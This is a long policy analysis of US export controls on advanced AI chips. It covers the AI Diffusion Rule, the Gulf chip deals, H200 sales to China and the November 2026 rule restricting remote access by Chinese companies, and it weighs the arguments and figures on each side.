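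Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists leverage for deals with other countries as one of the rule's three priorities, along with controlling the technology and promoting American products. These priorities partly conflict, because a government has to sell its products to promote them but must be willing to refuse sales to have leverage.

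All of this assumed that China couldn't supply the chips instead, and in January 2025 the supporters had good evidence for that. Goodrich said nobody had found a data center outside China that used Chinese chips to match the computing power of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s. Heim had searched a database of about 700 AI systems, 260 of them with hardware details, and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910. Chinese factories were struggling to meet orders from Chinese companies, and a foreign buyer would have had to rewrite much of its software to use their chips. Goodrich expected some countries to avoid the licensing process, though, by buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the rule didn't cover but that runs finished models well.

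Heim thought the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's weakness in 2025 would last. Goodrich said the whole approach depended on separate controls on chipmaking machines, and called it "a house of cards" without them. The G42 deal is evidence that leverage can work, but G42 was a rich company that badly wanted the chips. Officials had to assume that dozens of governments with less money and less interest in AI would respond the same way.

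### The fear of losing data centers to cheaper countries

The case for a retention rule depends on what companies would do without one. Data centers need a lot of electricity and money, and the Gulf states offer both. An analyst interviewed by The Cipher Brief said American cloud companies saw the United Arab Emirates as a source of the energy and capital they argued was lacking at home. Goodrich thought a large technology company would build wherever someone offered it enough money. He feared the United States might find in ten years that its AI was in a desert, under the control of countries friendly with Russia and China.

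Anthropic compared this to earlier losses. The American share of world chip production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Chinese firms came to dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, both of which American researchers had helped to develop. Anthropic argued that companies couldn't build fully at home and abroad at the same time because chips and electrical equipment were in short supply. It warned that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centers to meet its own demand for compute.

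The comparison is imperfect because American companies would own many of the data centers built abroad, whereas the solar industry moved to Chinese firms. The forecast also hasn't come true so far. The American share of newly acquired AI compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, even though BIS never enforced the retention rule. This evidence is limited, because the older license requirements for the Gulf remained in place and Anthropic's deadline falls between 2028 and 2030.

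### Which countries the supporters would limit

Supporters disagreed most about friendly countries that were not close allies. Biden officials gave India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates the same cap. Other supporters wanted to treat such countries differently from one another.

| Supporter | Limits on countries | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Biden officials | One cap for every middle-tier country, doubled for governments that gave assurances | Easier terms for approved companies |
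| Anthropic | Keep the caps, but let countries with strong security and export controls move up a tier | Smaller license-free orders, more money for BIS |
| CNAS | Keep cap-like limits for countries able to overtake the United States, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Easy export of small quantities |
| IAPS | Strict import limits for any country that fails to uphold US controls, including allies | Technology to verify where chips are |

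CNAS proposed basing caps on whether a country had the means to become an AI power, so Poland and India would probably have had no cap. IAPS focused more on whether a government stopped smuggling, and would have limited a treaty ally that didn't. A wealthy Gulf state with excellent customs enforcement might therefore pass the IAPS test and still face a limit under the CNAS proposal.

Anthropic's support for strict limits fitted its business interests as well as its views on security. It buys large amounts of compute, and it told the government that American developers couldn't get enough. Fewer chips going abroad would probably have meant more for companies like Anthropic.

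### Doubts about paperwork and power

Many supporters of the rule weren't sure the government could administer it. Winter-Levy called it highly complex and full of compromises from a long dispute between agencies, and said it would take competent administration to avoid excessive licensing delays. CNAS urged officials to write only rules they had the capacity to enforce. Heim, however, argued that the rule could reduce the number of licenses, because a cloud company could get one approval for most of the world instead of one for each shipment. He also told ChinaTalk that export controls were a blunt tool. As ordinary chips improve, a fixed performance limit could eventually cover a powerful desktop computer.

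Electricity was a bigger problem. Winter-Levy thought the rule made sense only if the United States also reformed its permitting and energy policies, and Heim agreed that a government telling companies to build at home had to make building easier. Anthropic cited a projection that American AI would need another 50 gigawatts of power capacity by 2030. Patel doubted that all the chips kept out of other countries would be installed in the West, where data center space was already short. If he was right, strict limits abroad would have left some chips unsold and reduced total AI capacity.

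### The GAIN AI Act

After the Trump administration abandoned the rule, some members of Congress tried another way to keep chips in the United States. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them abroad. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, sponsored it as part of the annual defense bill. According to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, supporters said it would stop exports to China and other adversaries while American buyers were still waiting for the same chips.

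Unlike a retention rule, a priority rule like this restricts exports only when chips are in short supply. Suppose a chipmaker can produce one million chips a year, American customers want 900,000 and Chinese customers want 300,000. The American orders are filled first, leaving at most 100,000 chips for China. If production rises to 1.2 million, the chipmaker can fill every order and the priority rule has no effect. A retention rule would still apply, because it depends on where a company has placed its chips, not on whether other customers have unfilled orders.

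The Senate voted 77 to 20 for a version of the defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the White House opposed the act, which it thought would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology, and that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to remove it. By early December, people close to the negotiations expected the final bill to leave it out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) reports that the defense bill became law on December 18, 2025, without the GAIN AI Act.

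A year later Banks was promoting a different bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported on December 8 that the House had put the act into the new defense bill with two other export control measures, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The GAIN AI Act was not one of the three.

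## The case for selling widely under negotiated conditions

Nvidia and Oracle, a cloud company with data centers in many countries, opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025 Nvidia said the rule would waste an advantage that American companies had won by competing. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that it would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand it to China. That figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that about three-quarters of large AI clusters were in the United States, where the rule set no cap.

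The Trump administration adopted much of the companies' view. It wants as many countries as possible to run AI on American chips. When it worries about a particular buyer, it prefers to negotiate with that buyer or its government rather than set one cap for everyone.

### Market share as a form of power

One argument for selling widely is that extra sales help Nvidia pay for its next chip design, since designing a chip costs the same whether Nvidia sells one million or five million of them. A competitor that loses those sales has less to spend on catching up.

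The case for selling widely also rests on software. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting a lot of code. A country that fills its first data centers with Nvidia chips will therefore probably buy Nvidia again. President Trump's adviser David Sacks judged who was winning by market share. He thought the United States would have won if most of the world ran on American chips and models in five years, and lost if it ran on Huawei and DeepSeek.

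The companies argued that a cap defeats its own purpose, because a country that can't get enough Nvidia chips will buy Chinese ones, and Huawei will use the income and the new users to improve its products. China exported hardly any AI chips in early 2025, but that alone doesn't refute their forecast.

Both companies would have lost business under the rule. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia three months earlier, and a company with universal approval could have kept no more than 7 percent of its compute there. Microsoft, which is larger and had more room under percentage limits, took a milder position. Its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the numerical caps but keep the security standards. Their commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in strict limits too.

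On its merits, the argument for selling widely is weakest while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a cap on Malaysia changes who gets the chips but not how many American chips are in use. Huawei gains a customer only if it has chips to spare. A cap would cost American companies much more when supply was ample, and customers they lost then might not come back.

Buyers also differ in how closely software ties them to one kind of chip. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so the largest developers can evidently work with several kinds. A hospital in Thailand that uses a model over a network never deals with the chip. If it depends on anyone, it depends on the model's developer and the cloud company, so the market-share argument supports exporting American AI services more than exporting the hardware.

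### The Microsoft and G42 bargain

The model for the later deals came from the Biden years. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati company that had agreed to give up its Chinese holdings and Huawei equipment. Microsoft got a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a security agreement negotiated with the American and Emirati governments. The deal gave Microsoft a large customer and allowed the United States to have an American company watching G42 from inside.

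The chips arrived slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. The A100 is an older chip, about a third as powerful as an H100. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, the total is about 25,800 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country under its basic cap.

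### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The numbers became much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. According to press reports, the preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get 20 percent of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

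The AI Diffusion Rule could not have accommodated the Emirati agreement, whose American share was 400,000 chips a year. The five largest American owners held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 12.1 million H100-equivalents based on Stanford HAI's total. The rule's 7 percent limit would have let them place about 850,000 H100-equivalents in the Emirates, the same computing power as 224,000 GB300s.

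Saudi Arabia negotiated separately, mainly through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain first ordered 18,000 GB300s from Nvidia and later announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some for sites in the United States. The two governments signed an AI partnership that November. Reports of the Saudi deals didn't include a fixed split like the Emirati one.

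In the same month, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The old and new limits are compared below, converted into the same chip.

| Limit | GB300s (approx.) |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, cap for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 13,200 |
| The same cap, doubled for a government that gave assurances | 26,300 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, quota for one approved national company, end of 2025 | 26,400 |
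| Authorization for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 |
| Authorization for Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 |
| Reported Emirati agreement, per year | 500,000 |

The authorizations are only about a third larger than the quota an approved company would have had at that date under the rule the administration had refused to enforce. The plans for later years differ much more.

In July 2026 BIS turned part of the Emirati agreement into a regulation. It moved the United Arab Emirates into a favored country group but kept the license requirement for advanced chips there, with exceptions for the Emirati government and companies on an approved list. The list includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). State-owned corporations don't count as part of the government,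 so they still have to apply for licenses.

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). No earlier chip rule had included this condition. The law firm Steptoe warns exporters in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* that both approvals expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

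BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites as reasons the country's help in the war against Iran and its promise to prevent diversion, and notes that the Emiratis had reaffirmed their commitment to matching investments in American AI data centers. A fixed formula can't reward an ally for military help in this way. Other governments may also conclude that their access to chips will depend on matters unrelated to how well they guard the chips.

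G42 had finished the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus by December 8, 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). Their 200 megawatts of capacity is 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts, 19 months after the announcement. The buildings might hold around 100,000 chips, about as many as the Abilene site, which uses a similar amount of power. Their completion doesn't show that the chips have arrived. Nvidia said in October that the war had not changed its plans for the region, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026).

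Qatar may be following the same pattern. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, describes a deal for up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the Qatari company Qai and 200,000 for data centers that American companies would run. The post says Washington has not published parts of the deal. If the post's numbers are right, the American share would be two-thirds, compared with four-fifths in the Emirati agreement.

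### The American AI Exports Program

Gulf governments could pay for their own data centers. For countries that can't, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package for a foreign market, including chips, data systems, models, security and applications in fields such as health care or farming. If the department selects a package, federal agencies can support it with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The sellers must still obey export controls.

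The program uses a subsidy where the AI Diffusion Rule used a ceiling. It also removes part of the objection about software ties, because a customer that takes the whole package depends on American companies for its models and applications as well as its chips. A ministry that has built its tax system around an American model will find it harder to switch suppliers than a data center owner who can buy a different chip next year. But a loan guarantee doesn't increase the number of chips TSMC can make. While chips are in short supply, each one that goes into a subsidized package leaves another customer, often an American one, waiting.

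### The draft rule of early 2026

Early in 2026 the administration considered applying the method of the Gulf deals to the whole world. The draft rule that BIS sent to the White House in February would have required licenses for advanced chips going almost anywhere, with conditions that grew stricter as the installation grew larger. Press reports in March described these size bands:

| Size of installation, in GB300s | H100-equivalents (approx.) | Main conditions |
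|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | up to 3,800 | Simple review, with possible exemptions |
| Larger clusters | 3,800 to 758,000 | Approval in advance, with possible site visits and questions about the business |
| More than 200,000 for one company in one country | more than 758,000 | Security promises from the host government and investment in American AI |

The lowest band was more than twice as large as the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption of 1,700 H100s a year. The top band started at about 15 times the old country cap. No country would have had a fixed ceiling, and a buyer could have bought as many chips as its government was willing to bargain for.

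Supporters of the draft could say it reserved the hardest negotiations for the few sites large enough to matter for frontier AI. But it counted each company's installation separately, so four companies with 150,000 GB300s each would have brought a country 600,000 without reaching the top band. The investment demand also wasn't directly connected to security, because funding a data center in Texas doesn't stop anyone from moving chips out of a warehouse in Asia. It does keep more compute in the United States, as a retention rule would.

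The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach it took in its Middle East agreements and would not bring back the AI Diffusion Rule. It withdrew the draft on March 13. The administration had criticized its predecessor for imposing a worldwide license requirement, which made a similar requirement awkward.

### Selling H200s to China

The administration also applied the market-share argument to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS wrote the rule the next month. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip is under the limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second and was already on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

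The rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), limits volume by tying exports to American sales. For each model of chip, let *E* be the total TPP exported to China and Macau, and *U* the total TPP of the same model that American customers have received for use at home since it went on sale. The exporter must show that

*E* ≤ 0.5 × *U*.

If American customers have received 1.8 million H200s, for example, China can have 900,000. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data center company Introl, puts the maximum under the rule at 900,000 H200-equivalents, twice the capacity of China's own AI chip production.

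Unlike the retention rule, this limit counts past sales, so it can never fall. It stops rising when American customers switch from the H200 to newer chips. Each model has its own limit, so sales of AMD's chip don't use up any of Nvidia's allowance.

Exporters must also certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, that Chinese buyers will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely and keep military users out, and that an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The first condition resembles the priority that the GAIN AI Act would have created, though here the seller vouches for it and BIS checks.

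The testing requirement lets the government tax the chips as imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China, and President Trump put a 25 percent duty on chips that make this trip. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. The income from each sale gives the government a reason to approve sales that is unrelated to security.

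#### Dependence or extra compute

Supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers on CUDA and deprive Huawei of income. Officials reportedly also thought Huawei had nearly caught up, so refusing the H200 would achieve little. According to a report quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and they expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The committee replied that Huawei was getting around American controls by linking ever more of its weaker chips. Huawei's system uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, or more than five for each Nvidia chip. Matching one system also shows little about how many such systems Huawei can build.

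Opponents say the sales add to a rival's compute, and the addition could be large. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Each chip has at least the TPP of an H100. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, or roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so delivering all the approved chips would have increased its total by about half. The approved total is also more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed Poland.

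An H200 sold to China adds to the country's compute if Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make, but it replaces a Huawei chip if they have chips they can't sell. Chinese factories were struggling to fill orders in early 2025, and the Chinese government has since told companies to favor Chinese processors for running models, which protects Huawei's sales even when Nvidia chips are available. Under those conditions, most H200s would add to Chinese compute. The case for selling would improve if Chinese output grew beyond what the government could persuade companies to buy.

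Selling chips also gives up the control that comes with renting them out. An H200 in a Chinese data center will keep running after the United States stops sales. The United States can threaten to withhold only the next shipment and the support that goes with it.

Opinion in Congress only partly followed party lines. At a hearing in January, several Republicans backed the policy as long as BIS vetted the buyers carefully, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had deep concerns about Chinese access but defended the rule's conditions against Democratic critics. By November he was publishing the license records, and his committee noted that the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

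#### What reached China

Very little of this compute arrived, mostly because Beijing didn't want it to. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld report that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the exports so far "minimal". ByteDance and Tencent received the first Chinese import licenses in August.

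Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter ending October 25, and stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and had no plans for further shipments. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be around 80,000 H200s.

Other figures suggest far more. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the same price of $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue figures are better evidence because they come from its own accounts. The same report says several large Chinese internet companies had received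 about 10,000 H200s each.

The two governments' conditions may have helped to strand the chips. The American rule covers buyers in China but still presumes refusal for a Chinese company's data center elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing wanted each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong is one of the few places that can satisfy both conditions, because American export law treats it as part of China but it has its own customs border with the mainland.

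Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in China roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. Nvidia is therefore right that developers prefer its chips when they can get them. But a government that fears dependence can refuse the imports, and Beijing refused most of them, so the sales policy can create dependence only if Beijing cooperates.

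### Whether the deals are quotas

The administration's agreements contain most of what it disliked in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Emirati deal sets a number of chips for one country in one year and divides it between local and American companies. Its investment clause works like a retention rule because the Emiratis must add at least as much capacity in the United States as they build at home. An American company at the old 50 percent limit would have faced the same one-for-one ratio. Now, however, the foreign partner bears the obligation, and American cloud companies can place their own compute where they like, subject to licensing.

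The Chinese approvals look like company quotas too. Nvidia was allowed to sell exactly 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD got the same number for each of four buyers, including subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The repeated figure suggests that BIS applied a standard ceiling to each pair of seller and buyer. The published rule contains no such figure, and the public saw the pattern only because Mast released records that are normally confidential.

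Most countries have no deal because they don't need one. When BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it required licenses mainly for China, other countries of concern and the Gulf, so a Polish company could import as many chips as it could afford. Most of the 120 countries that the rule would have capped therefore gained access without negotiation. The market-share argument supports that result, but the exchange of chips for security conditions applies only where the United States still requires a license.

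Published caps should be easier to plan around than negotiated terms, but only if investors expect the next administration to keep them. In January 2025, a data center company in India, its competitors and its bank could all look up the country's limit through 2027 without lobbying an official. The limit was the same for every country in the tier. The United States dropped the caps four months later, before anyone had to comply with them.

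The negotiated policy has changed even more often. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China in April 2025, agreed to allow them in July, and asked for 15 percent of the revenue in August. It then approved the much better H200. Kessler later pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An exporter could benefit from such pressure one month and lose its license the next if the pressure reversed.

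A government with a negotiated deal can still be better off than it would be under a cap. The United Arab Emirates was offered far more chips than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it, and it could influence the terms by offering investment and military help. However, its largest AI company's approval expires in April 2027, while a data center takes years to build and longer to pay for itself.

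## The case for restricting Chinese users instead of whole countries

Country caps and the Gulf deals both limit how many chips go to a country. Other officials and lawmakers would rather limit who may use the chips. They worry that Chinese companies will train and run advanced models on American chips, wherever the chips are, and so help China's military and intelligence services. They think Brazil needs no cap, because a data center there that serves Brazilian banks doesn't add to that danger, however large it grows.

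A country cap alone can allow dangerous customers while blocking harmless ones. Suppose Malaysia could import up to 49,900 H100s, the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap, with no other conditions. Its data centers could rent all of them to ByteDance, and a Malaysian hospital that wanted one more chip couldn't import it. A rule restricting Chinese users would block ByteDance and let the hospital have its chip.

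US law already restricted Chinese companies that bought chips abroad, but not those that rented them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a license to buy 1,000 H100s, but not to rent them from another company there.

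The case for restricting Chinese users is strong on that gap but does little to address some other dangers. It gives no reason to limit a Gulf state that wants to become an AI power itself, which was CNAS's concern. Restricting users also doesn't protect model weights in a data center whose customers are all acceptable.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The main expression of this view is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau (BIS) calls it "a logical extension of existing controls" on physical chips. The official text uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

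A company now needs a license to send an advanced AI chip to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies to data centers in every foreign country, including close allies such as Japan. It also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller. BIS decides applications case by case.

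In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately ignores warning signs. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly.

The license requirement applies to moving the chip, not to the rental contract, so BIS can restrict remote access without declaring its old advice wrong. For chips already installed abroad, BIS relies on the legal concept of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in how an item is used. If a Malaysian data center bought chips for local customers in 2024 and takes on a large Chinese customer in 2027, it needs a license even if the chips never move. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

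The law firm also points out that foreign manufacturers can't use a common exemption. US export law often doesn't cover a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. The new control applies however small that share is, so an American chip remains controlled even inside a foreign server.

The control covers only chips that leave the United States, or that change hands or are put to a new use abroad. A Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in a Virginia data center without a license under this rule.

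### The threshold in chips

A "significant" amount means more than 12 million TPP. In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

The same total is about 333 B200s or 200 GB300s. The GB300s would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At $30,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million.

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) | What counts toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 12 million | 758 | Compute that one data center, or a linked group, provides to Chinese and other embargoed-country companies |
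| AI Diffusion Rule, small-order exemption | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | Chips that one buyer imports |
| AI Diffusion Rule, basic country cap | 790 million for 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | Licensed chips that all ordinary buyers in a country import |

The new rule is much looser for most data centers, even though the old country cap was about 66 times the new threshold. A site in Poland with a million H100s needs no license under this rule if it has no Chinese customers, but a site with 2,000 H100s needs one to rent half of them to Alibaba. BIS can also approve services above the threshold.

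BIS set the threshold far below what frontier training requires. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to train a model that reaches the AI Diffusion Rule's cutoff for sensitive models. BIS wanted to restrict running models as well as training them, and a low threshold also makes it harder to build a large cluster from many small rentals. Like the old country cap, the threshold is fixed in TPP, so it will allow fewer chips as they improve. If chips keep improving at the recent pace, 50 of the best will reach it about three years after the GB300.

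The rule adds up the compute at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites, each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold. If the sites are linked, they provide 14.2 million TPP together, and the operator needs a license. The law firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, so some operators may reorganize their networks instead of dropping those customers.

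### Existing services and recommendation systems

Data centers that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions", and a data center that can't buy new American chips will soon have an outdated product. Chips already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

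BIS has now set a deadline for remote services, but it was more lenient earlier in the year. Its May guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries didn't require legitimate data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips, at least until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos to show someone or which products to list first. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption would let a company such as ByteDance keep renting chips abroad to run a video feed, but it would still need a license to train a language model on them.

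The exemption departs from a purely user-based rule because the same customer gets different treatment depending on what it does. It is also hard to check compliance from outside, since the chips that rank videos can train other models, and a cloud company can normally see how heavily its machines are used but not what its customer is computing. An operator that relies on the exemption will need a contract that limits the use and a way to detect violations.

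### Licenses for five countries

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five were in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. While the plan was still being prepared, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in a headline.

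The return to country-based rules follows from a weakness in the user test, which requires a license only if the exporter knows who will use the chips. When a smuggler gives a false customer and address, an honest exporter sees an ordinary sale and never applies. A license requirement for the whole country lets officials examine the sale before the chips leave. The country requirement is therefore aimed mainly at smuggling, while the control on remote access covers chips that are rented openly.

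This reasoning doesn't require a cap, and BIS didn't set one. Malaysia can import any number of chips if officials approve the shipments. This suits a country with many honest buyers better than a fixed cap would, provided that BIS processes licenses quickly. Long delays would restrict shipments much as a cap would, but without a published limit.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system or bans on particular companies. A country's access to chips can therefore still depend on its government's conduct, even when a buyer has done nothing wrong.

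The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made through a third country, for example by setting up a design office in Singapore and passing off an AI processor as something else. Companies that make or package advanced chips must presume that a design is for a data center AI chip, and so subject to strict controls, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or in some cases its parent company, is in a place where AI chips can't be sent without a license.

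### The exemption for American companies

A company headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is American, doesn't need the country license for these five destinations as long as the seller reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption doesn't remove the control on remote access, so Microsoft would still need a license to send chips to a Singapore data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba.

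Like the AI Diffusion Rule's retention rule, the exemption treats American headquarters as a reason for trust and makes it easier for American cloud companies to supply computing power abroad under American supervision. Neither gives local companies the same freedom.

The retention rule and the exemption have very different effects on where the chips go. The retention rule would have limited an American company with one million H100-equivalents to 70,000 in Malaysia. Under the exemption, it could place 300,000 or 600,000 there without adding any at home. The exemption keeps compute under American ownership but doesn't keep it in the United States. It may draw data centers abroad, because an American company now has an advantage over local competitors in Malaysia that it wouldn't have in Texas.

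The change hurts allied companies. A Japanese company could have received universal approval under the AI Diffusion Rule and built in Singapore within the percentage limits. It now needs a license for its chips there, while an American competitor doesn't. If the only concern were Chinese users, a Japanese operator that screened its customers well would deserve the same exemption. One practical reason for the difference is that BIS may find American companies easier to investigate and punish, but the exemption also favors American business.

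### Hidden owners and split orders

Critics can object that a data center often can't tell who its customer is. A Chinese developer can rent through a shell company in a third country or through a reseller. The rule depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, so a company that moves its head office to Singapore and brings in new owners could fall outside it while employing the same engineers.

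Defenders of the rule can reasonably argue that operators can vet large orders. Few customers want $23 million worth of hardware, and an operator can ask such a customer for its ownership records, its source of funds and the names of its engineers, then repeat the checks later. Banks already make similar checks before opening large accounts. But a large order doesn't guarantee close scrutiny, as shown by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that US officials suspect of passing chips to China.

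A customer could also split its order without hiding its identity. To rent 10,000 H100s without triggering the license requirement, a Chinese company would need at least 14 unlinked data centers, each providing no more than 757. That is inconvenient but possible in a region with many operators.

The threshold is a better barrier to training models than to serving customers. Chips training one large model must exchange results constantly, so spreading them across 14 sites slows the work considerably, and connecting the sites closely enough to help could make them count as "linked". A finished model is much easier to spread out, because each copy needs only a small number of chips and can answer users without communicating with the others. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond in roughly this way, training models in China and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*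 (2026).

Operators also can't always tell when the linking provision applies. If a customer connects machines that it rents from 14 unrelated companies, each company sees only its own share. BIS could ask operators to report large Chinese customers below the threshold and then compare the reports, but this would mean more paperwork for every operator.

### How much the government decides for itself

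The other main objection is that the rule gives officials too much discretion. It sets an exact threshold but no comparable figure for how much BIS will approve above it. Officials can also add countries, decide that a government has tolerated evasion, and choose the punishment when existing services miss their deadline.

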